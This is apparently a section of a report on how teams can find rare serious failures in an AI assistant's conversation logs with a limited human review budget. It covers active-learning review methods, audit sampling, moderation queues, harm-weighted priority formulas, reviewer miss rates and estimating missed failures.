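Even when training ended at the best point, random selection needed between about 2 and 16 times as many reviews as top-ranked selection. Uncertainty-based selection came close to top-ranked selection if training ended at the right point, but ending it at the wrong one could add a great many reviews. On task A, ending training after 8,000 documents led to 12,000 reviews in total, while ending it after 2,000 led to 210,000. By the end of training, reviewers have read most of the documents with middling scores. They then work quickly through the high-scoring ones, and if that doesn't bring recall to 75%, they have to read large numbers of low-scoring ones. With top-ranked selection, the team never has to choose when to end training.

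The experiments also show that starting from a random sample can greatly increase the number of reviews needed. On task 203, Cormack and Grossman started with 1,000 random documents instead of keyword results, and only two of them were relevant. Top-ranked selection then needed 637,000 reviews to reach 75% recall, instead of 6,000. Reviewing documents in random order would have taken about 543,000. On the other seven tasks, a random start made little or no difference.

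Keywords helped because they raised the share of relevant documents. On task 203, the share rose from 0.25% to 3.4%, so the 1,000 starting documents included about 34 relevant ones. The same fourteenfold increase would help little in finding the assistant's serious failures, because it would raise their share from 0.001% to about 0.014%, and 1,000 starting conversations would contain 0.14 failures on average. Relevant documents in these tasks were 250 to 3,900 times as common as serious failures in the running example. Reviewers also read 0.8% to 4.4% of each collection to reach 75% recall, whereas the assistant's reviewers can read 0.02% of conversations.

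Cormack and Grossman argue that a random training set can leave out whole classes of relevant documents, just as a hand-picked one can. They were replying to some lawyers who had argued that training documents must be a random sample to avoid this problem. In their example, a collection has a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but would have a 37% chance of containing no relevant spreadsheets. If it contains none, the classifier may treat every spreadsheet as irrelevant.

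Cormack and Grossman have followed up the experiment several times. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) removed the settings that had to fit a particular topic or collection, so a user can start with a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document. This suits a team that has only one serious failure, reported in a complaint, to start from. *Comparing four Technology-Assisted Review (TAR) protocols on the RCV1-v2 dataset* ran the methods on a standard collection of news stories and added a version of passive training that starts with keywords.

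The 2016 TREC contest tested whether people could improve on an automatic search. It scored methods by R-precision, the yield when the number of reviews equals the number of relevant documents, at which point yield and recall are the same. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that the automatic baseline scored 0.71, while two teams that combined a program with human judgment scored 0.67 and 0.51. The paper also examines how far other differences between the methods might explain the gap. Cormack and Grossman co-wrote all these follow-up studies, so tests by independent researchers would make the evidence more convincing.

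### Choosing tax returns to audit

Finding documents for a lawsuit is almost purely a matter of discovery. The US tax agency, the IRS, needs its audits both to find people who underpay and to estimate the tax gap, the total that people owe but don't report. It has used separate audits for the two aims, examining a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns each year to estimate the gap and picking other returns because they look suspicious.

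In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) looked for a single selection method that could serve both aims. They used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a test population with known answers. Each year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. It received the results a year later, as the IRS often does, and used them to improve its predictions of how much tax each audit would recover.

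Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, can reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predictions. It transforms the remaining predictions with an adjustable curve and sorts the returns into bins with similar values. For each remaining audit, it picks a bin at random, favoring bins with higher expected revenue, and then picks a random return from that bin. The steeper the curve, the more the audits concentrate on suspicious returns. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the program can estimate the average underpayment by weighting each audited return by the inverse of its chance.

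The table compares it with simpler methods. "Greedy" always audits the returns with the highest predictions, and the mixed method also audits some at random. Bias and spread refer to the estimate of the average underpayment and are given as percentages of the true value. Spread is the standard deviation over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that recovered under $200 |
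|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy, estimate from the model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mixed, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Mixed, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

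In the steadier setting, the bins recovered 7% less tax than greedy selection and more than three times as much as random audits. Their estimate had a spread of 24.5%, compared with 14.7% for random audits, so 600 audits gave only as much precision as about 216 random ones. Moving from the revenue setting to the steadier one cost $1 million over the nine years and reduced the spread by about a fifth.

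On these figures, the mixed method with a model-based estimate is the most accurate in a typical year. Its bias and spread give a combined error of about 10%, compared with 25% for the steadier bins, because its model also uses data from earlier years, while the bins use only the current year's audits. Henderson and colleagues still consider its bias unacceptable for many public purposes. More repetitions don't remove the bias, and nobody can tell how large it is without a random sample. A model-based estimate would be riskier still for the assistant, since a model trained without examples of a certain type of failure would count it as zero.

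Tax errors are also very common. Nearly half of the random audits recovered at least $200, so the program had many examples from the start. With 100 failures among 10 million conversations, finding just one in a low-scoring bin could change the estimate substantially, as in other weighted samples.

### Adaptive methods for language models

OpenAI uses a method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) to evaluate the safety of its models more efficiently. It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify the data most worth evaluating. The name suggests that LASER uses the loop described above, with a reasoning model doing at least some of the labelling.

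The combination makes sense because a logistic classifier needs far less computation than a reasoning model. The classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so a team could rescore all 10 million conversations after every round. If a reasoning model then labelled the top 5,000 in each of ten rounds, it would cover 50,000 conversations, 25 times the human budget, and people could read the ones it flagged. The cold start would be less severe but would remain, because 50,000 random conversations have only about a 39% chance of containing any of the 100 failures.

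Two other methods from 2026 generate new outputs instead of sampling existing logs. A developer can use them to find dangerous inputs, but not to identify users who have already received a harmful answer.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, published in September, is about prompts that look safe after a few tries. The researchers gave 5,694 risky prompts to two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and collected five responses to each prompt. They trained a classifier on the results, using each prompt's embedding and features of its wording, then used it to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe response. To check the ranking, they generated another 150 responses to every prompt.

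For Qwen, 4,923 prompts looked safe at first, but 790 of them (16%) produced an unsafe response in the longer test. Among the top 10% of the ranking, 41% produced one, so a tester who retested only that top 10% would have found 25% of the hidden failures. For Gemma, where hidden failures were rarer, the tester would have found 19%. A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, did almost as well, finding 24% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 17% for Gemma.

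The extra responses barely changed the estimated failure rate. Qwen gave unsafe responses 7.50% of the time in the short test and 7.54% in the long one, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. A developer who wanted only the overall rate could have stopped after five responses per prompt.

Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses. A prompt counts as a hidden failure if the judge marks even one of its 150 new responses as unsafe. If the judge wrongly marked one safe response in 4,000 as unsafe, about 3.7% of completely safe prompts would count as hidden failures, close to the 3.8% reported for Gemma. That error rate is too low to explain the figure for Qwen.

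*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a way to measure failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Uniform sampling would need about 10 million runs to measure a rate that low with a standard error of a tenth of the rate. The paper's method needs far fewer because it learns where the failures are. The researchers turned school maths problems into templates with variable numbers. On one template, about 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from certain values, such as those that required it to multiply 35 by 43.

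In the cross-entropy method, a program draws inputs, runs the model on them, and shifts its sampling distribution towards the inputs that led to failures. It repeats this until most draws come from the dangerous region. Importance weights then correct the estimated failure rate for the skewed sampling. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. A saving of that size would reduce 10 million runs to about 64,000.

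As Kim and colleagues point out, no one can explain in advance why a model fails on particular numbers, so a tester would have been unlikely to guess them. The program could find them because a template has only a few values to vary. A conversation has no such set of values, so a team would first have to describe conversations by features such as topic, language and length. If dangerous doses were unrelated to those features, the program could not learn where to find them.

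### When the loop finds only one type of failure

A loop that has found one type of failure tends to keep searching for that type. Suppose reviewers have read all 50 of a conversation's nearest neighbours and found one failure. The neighbour formula gives that conversation a 2% chance of being a failure, while a conversation in an unread part of the log still has its starting value of 0.001%. The program therefore scores the first conversation about 2,000 times higher, even though reviewers have just found no failure in 49 of its neighbours.

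Cormack and Grossman doubt that such a bias could last in their method, because reviewers eventually exhaust the easy-to-find documents and the program then selects others. This is a good argument in lawsuits, where reviewers continue until they have found most of the relevant documents. It is less reassuring when the budget is fixed, because 2,000 reviews may all go to one type of failure.

People who study adaptive methods call this the trade-off between exploitation (using existing knowledge) and exploration (trying something new). One remedy is to reserve a share of the reviews for exploration. Another is a diversity rule, such as a limit on reviews of conversations that resemble any one known failure.

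We can test both on an invented version of the running example. Suppose the 10,000 conversations with the highest screening scores contain 80 of the 100 failures. Fifty of these are type A, scattered among 2,000 similar-looking conversations. Twenty are type B, among 200 similar-looking conversations, and the other ten are unrelated to one another. The team knows about type A from a complaint. If reviewers find one type B failure, they read the rest of the 200 conversations in its group. The table shows the results for 2,000 reviews.

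| Rule | Chance of discovering type B | Average number of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Read only conversations like type A | 0% | 50 |
| Use 10% of reviews on random conversations from the whole log | 0.04% | 45 |
| Use 10% on other high-scoring conversations | 40% | 51 |
| Use 20% on other high-scoring conversations | 64% | 50 |
| Limit type A to half of the reviews | 93% | 44 |

Sampling randomly from the whole log is almost useless for discovery here, since it finds five fewer failures and practically never leads to type B. Exploring among the other high-scoring conversations reduces the number of failures found by little or nothing on average, because finding type B more than makes up for the reviews used to look for it. Limiting type A to half of the reviews misses six failures of a known type but gives a 93% chance of discovering a new type. A developer would probably accept that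 tradeoff, but someone who has to warn the affected users might not.

These results depend on the screening score giving high values to types of failure that nobody has seen. If type B scored no higher than an ordinary conversation, the exploration share would miss it too. The team could then explore with a different signal, such as clusters or user complaints.

Random exploration worked much better on tax returns. When 10% of audits were chosen at random, the bias of the model's estimate fell from 16.4% to 6.1%, and the tax recovered fell by only 5%. Greedy selection recovered the most tax. Henderson and colleagues think this is partly because its noisy predictions often led it to audit returns much like those in a random sample, but they warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

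They also tested a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that the program selects more returns whose outcome it can't predict well. With this rule, the program audited more people with high incomes than it did with greedy selection, but it recovered no more tax. Outcomes may be harder to predict for people with high incomes, however many audits the program learns from. The assistant's team could have the same trouble with conversations where its policy is unclear.

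Smaller batches give the program more chances to adjust what it selects. When Cormack and Grossman reduced the batch from 1,000 documents to 100, top-ranked selection did slightly better but took ten times as much computing. If reviewers read 2,000 items in total, the difference could be larger, because batches of 1,000 would let the program learn from the reviewers only once before they read the final batch.

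A diversity rule also needs a way to tell which failures are alike. If the program compares embeddings, one jailbreak in five languages might count as five types and take up most of the reviews despite the limit on each type. Two different dosing errors might count as one type, and the limit would then restrict the search for both. Reviewers can correct this by labelling the cause of each failure they confirm, which takes little extra time because they have just read the conversation.

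## Ranking by harm, and the errors reviewers make

The methods described so far give a failure that costs someone $200 the same weight as one that could kill. A team that took harm into account would read its queue in a different order. The methods also rely on reviewers recognising every failure they read, and a team that allowed for missed failures would have to trust its findings less.

### A priority formula

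Let $p$ be the probability that an output is a failure, $h$ the harm if it is, $c$ the chance that a review would prevent that harm, and $t$ the time the review takes. The harm a reviewer can expect to prevent per minute is

$$\text{priority} = \frac{p \, h \, c}{t}.$$

Ranking by probability alone gives the same order only if $h$, $c$ and $t$ are the same for every output.

Accounting for review time can reverse a ranking. Suppose the record of a long agent task has a 20% chance of containing a failure and takes 40 minutes to read, while a short reply about medicine has a 5% chance and takes two minutes. If the possible harm and the chance of preventing it are the same for both, ranking by probability of failure puts the agent record first. But in 40 minutes a reviewer could read 20 such replies and find one failure on average, compared with 0.2 from reading the agent record.

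The chance of preventing harm can also change the ranking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant helped a user send money to a scammer three weeks ago, and a 10% chance that an agent will pay a forged invoice tomorrow. Both cases involve the same sum and take the same time to read. The bank recovers only 5% of old transfers, but a reviewer could stop 90% of pending payments. Multiplying the probability of harm, $p$, by the chance of preventing or reversing it, $c$, gives 0.025 for the old transfer and 0.09 for the pending payment, so the reviewer should start with the payment.

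This calculation leaves out what the team learns. The money from the old transfer is probably gone, but if the conversation reveals a new type of failure, the team should also count the future harm that a fix would prevent.

The formula also needs true probabilities, not just scores in the right order. For the judge whose 99% scores meant a true probability of about 0.1% in the running example, a score of 50% means about 0.001%. With the raw scores, a conversation scored at 50% would outrank one scored at 99% if its potential harm were twice as great. With the true probabilities, its potential harm would have to be about 100 times as great.

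### A test of the formula

Park and colleagues use nearly the same formula and call the result review value. They tested it on 720 answers to questions about company finances and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, each with one of five kinds of deliberately introduced error. They report two measures, both of which are better when lower:

- The *wrong-answer exposure ratio* is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed.
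- *Post-repair residual exposure* also counts wrong answers that somebody reviewed but that the benchmark's rules treat as impossible to correct from the evidence.

The table gives the results for a budget of 20%, or 144 reviews. The last column follows from the second measure.

| Ranking | Wrong-answer exposure | Post-repair exposure | Repairable errors reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 | 32 |
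| Probability of error | 0.605 | 0.881 | 43 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 | 102 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.600 | 144 |

The two serious rankings found almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the maximum possible with 144 reviews. Ranking by review value more than doubled the number of repairable wrong answers found.

Much of this gain depends on assumptions in the benchmark. The researchers gave each kind of error a repair score by hand, from 1.00 for a wrong number, which a reviewer can look up, to 0.09 for a claim that stretches a finding too far. When measuring success, they counted every wrong number as repairable and no stretched claim as repairable. The ranking therefore favoured roughly the same errors that counted as repairable. When the researchers raised both components of the repair score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888 for review value against 0.881 for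 probability). It remained after all random changes of up to 0.1 and after 84% of those of up to 0.3.

No human reviewer tried to repair anything, and every review in the main test took the same time. By the benchmark's severity weights, the review-value ranking left more of the harm in unread outputs, 67% against 55%, because the most severe errors had low repair scores. That would make it a poor choice for catching serious failures. A reviewer who can't work out the correct dose can still warn the patient, so $c$ should cover every way of preventing harm, not only corrections.

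The advantage in repairable errors remained when only 5% of the answers were wrong, though that rate is still 5,000 times the prevalence in the running example.

### Queues on content platforms

Social networks have ranked posts for human review in this way for years. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe the system at Facebook, where they worked. A user report or a classifier's flag creates a job, which the system sends to a queue for its language, region and suspected violation. A job's review value depends on the post's predicted views, its severity and the time needed to review it.

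Predicted views matter because a reviewer can't prevent views that have already happened. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a related measure, called integrity value:

$$(\text{predicted future views} + \text{constant}) \times \text{severity}.$$

By this measure, a post that a million people saw yesterday but hardly anyone will see tomorrow ranks below an equally severe new post that is about to spread. The constant presumably keeps severe posts with small audiences from dropping out of the queue.

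A video's future views are hard to predict. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that waiting briefly to see whether a video takes off can be better than reviewing it immediately.

Volunteers often use looser rules. According to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit moderators, some work through the queue in the order it appears, while others put severe reports first. Several begin with posts that an automatic filter has removed, so they can quickly restore any removed by mistake.

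#### Deadlines and backlogs

Facebook also sets deadlines for some queues. For one of them, Makhijani and colleagues tested the priority

$$p_{\text{escalate}} + \alpha \cdot \text{commit}(t),$$

where $p_{\text{escalate}}$ is the predicted chance that a job will need escalation and $\text{commit}(t)$ grows with the time it has waited. With a larger $\alpha$, fewer jobs miss the deadline, but urgent ones wait longer. If $\alpha$ is zero, a job with a low predicted risk may never reach a reviewer.

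Delays grow quickly when reviewers have almost no spare time. In one of the paper's examples, reviewers had 1,660 hours for 1,601 hours of work, and the average job took about three minutes from arrival to decision. Reassigning one queue raised the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, and the average rose to 22 minutes. A team that plans to keep its reviewers busy all the time should therefore expect long waits whenever the number of flags rises.

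A whole queue can also go unreviewed if its reviewers can be assigned to a more important queue that never empties. Facebook's alternative to strict ranking gives each group of queues a share of the reviewers' time, such as 60% for one group and 40% for another.

Platforms may be able to afford more reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a review process in which a model chooses which tweets people check. At the staffing levels that platforms report, reviewers could not catch most hate speech. A larger staff guided by the model could have prevented most engagement with hate speech, at a cost below the maximum fines that regulators can impose.

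#### Delayed harm

The harm from a conversation with an assistant depends on what the user does next, not on how many people view it. Someone who asks about a dose may take it within minutes, before a reviewer opens the conversation. A mistake in a tax return does no harm until the user files it.

Deadlines affect the order of review. Suppose a reviewer has time for one case today and one tomorrow. Stopping a suspicious payment due tonight would prevent 0.9 units of expected harm, and correcting a tax return due in April would prevent 2. The formula puts the tax return first, but the payment will have gone through by tomorrow. Reviewing the payment today and the tax return tomorrow prevents 2.9 units instead of 2. The team should rank cases by how much expected harm a delay would add, though if it keeps postponing tax returns, it will have to review them all in April.

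Grouping near-identical items reduces reviewers' work, whatever order they review them in. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes how platforms do this with posts, so that one decision covers many of them. If 60 users got the same dangerous answer from the same jailbreak, a reviewer could confirm the failure once and the company could then warn all 60.

### Why people miss rare failures

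People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the experiment needed about 2,000 images at the 1% rate to include even a small number of tools. The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

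The two common explanations are that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and that they want stronger evidence before they say a target is present.

Trained reviewers also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital breast-screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session. The news report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* gives the miss rates as 30% in normal work and 12% in the session, where half of the images showed cancer.

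The effect can be much larger at even lower prevalence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Some of these misses are slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often answer too quickly when targets are rare, and correct many of these mistakes when given the chance. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite later work in which the chance to correct answers did not help with harder searches. An undo button is easy to add and worth having, but it won't help a reviewer who never noticed that a dose was dangerous.

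Reviewers may also miss errors because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets with a prevalence of 10% or 50%, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If the same is true of people who read transcripts, shorter shifts may help more than telling reviewers to be careful.

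All these experiments used images, and a 30% miss rate may not carry over to text. If the effect does carry over, the miss rate should depend on how common failures are among the outputs reviewers read, not in the whole log. Reviewers reading the assistant's log at random would see one failure in 100,000 conversations. In a queue with a yield of 4.5%, they would see one in about 22 and have more reason to stay alert. A good detector may therefore show reviewers more failures and also help them miss fewer of the ones they read.

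### What a 30% miss rate does to the findings

Suppose the assistant's reviewers miss 30% of the serious failures they read, regardless of how the team chose the outputs. The table compares the results with those of perfect reviewers. The type B example is the search that used 10% of its reviews on other high-scoring conversations.

| Result | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who miss 30% |
|---|---|---|
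| Failures found with a perfect ranking and 2,000 reviews | 100 | 70 |
| Failures found when a detector flags 90 of them in a queue of 2,000 | 90 | 63 |
| Chance of discovering type B | 40% | 30% |
| Random reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding a failure | 300,000 | about 430,000 |
| Upper limit after 2,000 random reviews that find nothing | 15,000 failures | about 21,400 failures |

The last figure comes from the rule of three. If reviewers recognise only 70% of failures, 2,000 reviews are as informative as 1,400 perfect ones, so the upper limit on the failure rate is $3/1{,}400$, or 0.214%. If reviewers recognised only 27% of failures, as in the game, the upper limit would be about 56,000 failures.

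False alarms can distort an estimate even more. Suppose reviewers mistake one harmless conversation in 1,000 for a serious failure. A random sample of 2,000 would then produce, on average, about two false findings and 0.02 real ones. The team would estimate about 10,000 failures when there were 100. A second person should therefore check every reported failure, which takes little time because there are so few of them.

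### Deference to machine verdicts

Reviewers who can see a machine's output may stop checking for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Reviewers of a detector's queue can make both. They may confirm a false alarm because the detector scored it 99%, or check the highlighted passage and overlook a worse one further down.

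Kunar tested whether the timing of the machine's advice matters. Students searched for cancer in 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained it. The advice was a red box, which marked the cancer correctly in 60 of those 100 images, marked the wrong place in 20, and was absent from the other 20. The students missed 29% of the cancers when the box appeared with the image. They missed 21% when they had to answer before seeing the box and could then change their answer, with no significant rise in false alarms.

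The drawback of answering first was that some students stuck to a wrong answer. When the box was correct, students missed 11% of the cancers if they answered first and 6% if they saw the box from the start. In a separate experiment, the students could choose whether to see the box after their first answer. They asked for it only 34% of the time and missed 32% of the cancers. A review team should therefore ask for a verdict first and then show the machine's assessment every time.

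A passing test result can influence reviewers in the same way as a machine's verdict. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to oversee a coding agent on six short tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic checks. Although the instructions said that these checks covered only basic functions, participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which verdicts to recheck.

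Rarity can't explain these misses, since two thirds of the tasks had a defect of some kind. Time spent on the task seems more important. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time they needed to repair the code.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects on the task immediately after one where the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and only six people contributed to the second group.

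#### Long agent records

Reviewers are most tempted to take shortcuts when they have a lot to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

At three minutes each, the assistant's 2,000 reviews take 100 hours. In the same time, people could review only 150 agent records at 40 minutes each. Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

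Highlighting suspicious steps can be worthwhile even if it makes reviewers more dependent on the machine, because it saves so much time. Suppose highlights cut the time to read a record from 40 minutes to five, and the miss rate rises from 21% to 29%, as it did when Kunar's students saw the box from the start. In the same number of hours, reviewers would read eight times as many records and find about seven times as many failures, if the extra records were just as likely to contain one. They would still miss almost everything outside the highlighted steps, so the team should also have reviewers read a few records in full without highlights.

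### Second reviews

If two reviewers each miss 30% of failures independently, both will miss only 9%. Real misses overlap more than this because some failures are hard for everyone. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched some of the same images twice. They missed the same kind of target both times in 12.8% of cases, almost twice the 6.8% expected by chance. If reviewers' misses overlap to a similar degree, both will miss about 17% of failures, and a second reading will raise the share caught from 70% to about 83%.

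With a fixed budget, each second reading replaces a first reading of another output. A first reading catches 70% of the failures in a group of outputs, and a second catches another 13%. Reading the same group twice therefore finds more failures only if they are more than about five times as common there as in the next group in the queue. For example, if the top 1,000 conversations contain 80 failures and the next 1,000 contain 10, reading the first group twice finds about 66 failures and reading both groups once finds 63. If the next 1,000 contain 40, reading both groups once finds 84.

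Second reviews make more sense for a small number of doubtful cases. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used a model trained on moderators' past decisions to predict which cases they would disagree about, and sent those to a panel. In the study, the system helped moderators settle difficult cases with more confidence. It can't help with a failure that all the moderators would overlook.

### Planted test cases

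A team can also add known failures to the queue without telling reviewers which ones. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener correctly detects one, the system immediately shows a message that the weapon was a test.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases improve detection of real ones. Volunteers searched for rare letters among similar shapes, and some trials contained planted targets and were followed by feedback. In one experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

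The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, volunteers looked for a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets made people look first at similar shapes, rather than search more of the image. If this applies to conversations, planting ones that contain dangerous doses won't make reviewers more likely to notice flattery.

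Other results are less encouraging. Chen and Howe compared planted cases with double reading for the same workload. Planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were not clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial. Accepting more false alarms to catch more failures may still be worthwhile when the failures are serious, because a second reviewer can remove false alarms with little effort, while nobody will look again at a failure that the first reviewer passed.

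Planting failures moderately reduces the number of real outputs reviewed, by 10% if 200 of the assistant's 2,000 reviews go to planted failures. Suppose it also lowers the miss rate from 30% to 16%, the rates in the 2005 experiment at prevalences of 1% and 10%. Reviewers would then recognise 84% of the failures they read instead of 70%, so they would find about 8% more real failures overall, despite reading fewer real outputs. If the miss rate fell only to 25%, they would find slightly fewer than without planting.

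A smaller number of planted cases is enough to measure the miss rate. If reviewers miss 15 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. This estimate applies only to failures about as hard to spot as the planted ones. The team also has to exclude planted cases from its failure counts, because the team wrote those failures itself.

### Specialist reviewers

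Reviewers miss some errors because they don't know the subject well enough. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, Python beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that teams should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject rather than how often they use AI.

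If a general reviewer recognises 30% of dangerous doses and a pharmacist recognises 90%, a pharmacist who reads 200 conversations will find as many as a general reviewer who reads 600. But specialists are scarce, and Makhijani and colleagues note that matching each case with the best reviewer can make it wait longer. For an urgent case, an immediate review by a competent general reviewer may be better than a later one by a pharmacist.

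### Who may read the conversations

Each extra reviewer is another stranger reading users' private messages. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* for 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the answers so that OpenAI could improve its models. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

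Targeted review can intrude on users' privacy more than random review. A detector for suicidal thoughts or medical errors selects some of the most private conversations in the log, and a reviewer who receives all of a flagged user's conversations learns far more about that person than a single conversation would reveal. A company can limit this by using a model to screen conversations first, showing people only the passages they need, and restricting the most sensitive queues to a few trained employees, though this restriction makes it harder to bring in outside specialists.

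Removing personal details can also remove the evidence a reviewer needs to judge harm. A dose that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a child of three, and a reviewer can't tell whether the dose is safe if the software has deleted the patient's age and weight. Replacing "three years old" with "a small child" would protect the family's privacy and still let the reviewer recognise the danger.

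Some conversations may be off limits to reviewers because of a user's settings or a business customer's contract. If reviewers can't open 20% of the assistant's conversations, and failures are as common there as elsewhere, no ranking can raise recall above 80%. The team can't check whether failures are as common there, because a random sample would exclude those conversations too.

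## Estimating the failures that review missed

Reviewers aren't allowed to open some conversations, and they never open millions of others because no rule selects them. To know its recall, a team has to estimate how many failures the unselected conversations contain. It can sample them, compare the failures that two detectors catch, or use human labels to correct a model judge's labels.

### Why yield doesn't reveal recall

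If a review finds $k$ failures and misses $M$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{k}{k+M}.$$

Yield depends on the number of failures found, $k$, and the number of reviews, but not on the total number of failures in the log, $M$. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 flagged conversations and find 40 failures, a yield of 2%. Recall is 80% if the log contains 50 failures and 1% if it contains 4,000, but the reviewers see the same queue in both cases.

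Yield can rise while recall falls. If the team in the 50-failure case raises the cut-off so that the detector flags only 500 conversations, and 30 of them are failures, yield triples to 6% but recall drops from 80% to 60%. A manager who tracked only yield would think the detector had improved.

### Sampling the unflagged remainder

Near the end of a document review, lawyers often draw a random sample from the documents they are about to set aside and count the relevant ones. They call this an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate. With $N_u$ outputs in the unflagged remainder, and $k_u$ failures among $n_u$ sampled, the estimated number missed is

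$$\hat M = N_u\,\frac{k_u}{n_u}.$$

The test works well when the targets are common. Suppose lawyers have found 4,000 relevant documents and are about to set aside 90,000 others. A random sample of 1,500 from the 90,000 contains 15 relevant ones, or 1%, so they estimate they have missed 900. That gives a recall of 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 89%.

In the assistant example, the detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% leaves about 9.9 million conversations unflagged, 10 of which are serious failures. Reviewers who read 1,500 of these conversations at random have a 0.15% chance of finding a serious failure. If they find none, then by the rule of three the failure rate among the unflagged conversations could be as high as 0.2%, or 19,800 failures. Even if the team knew that the flagged queue held exactly 90 failures, it could conclude only that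 the detector's recall was between 0.5% and 100%.

If reviewers also overlook 30% of the failures they read, the limit rises to about 28,300. To show that recall is at least 80%, the team would need about 1.2 million reviews that find no failures, done by people who never overlook one.

A low elusion rate can be misleading by itself. If the assistant's detector broke and flagged nothing, the elusion rate would equal the prevalence, which is only 0.001%. The team has to multiply the rate by the size of the remainder and compare the result with the number of failures it has found.

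#### Using the score within the remainder

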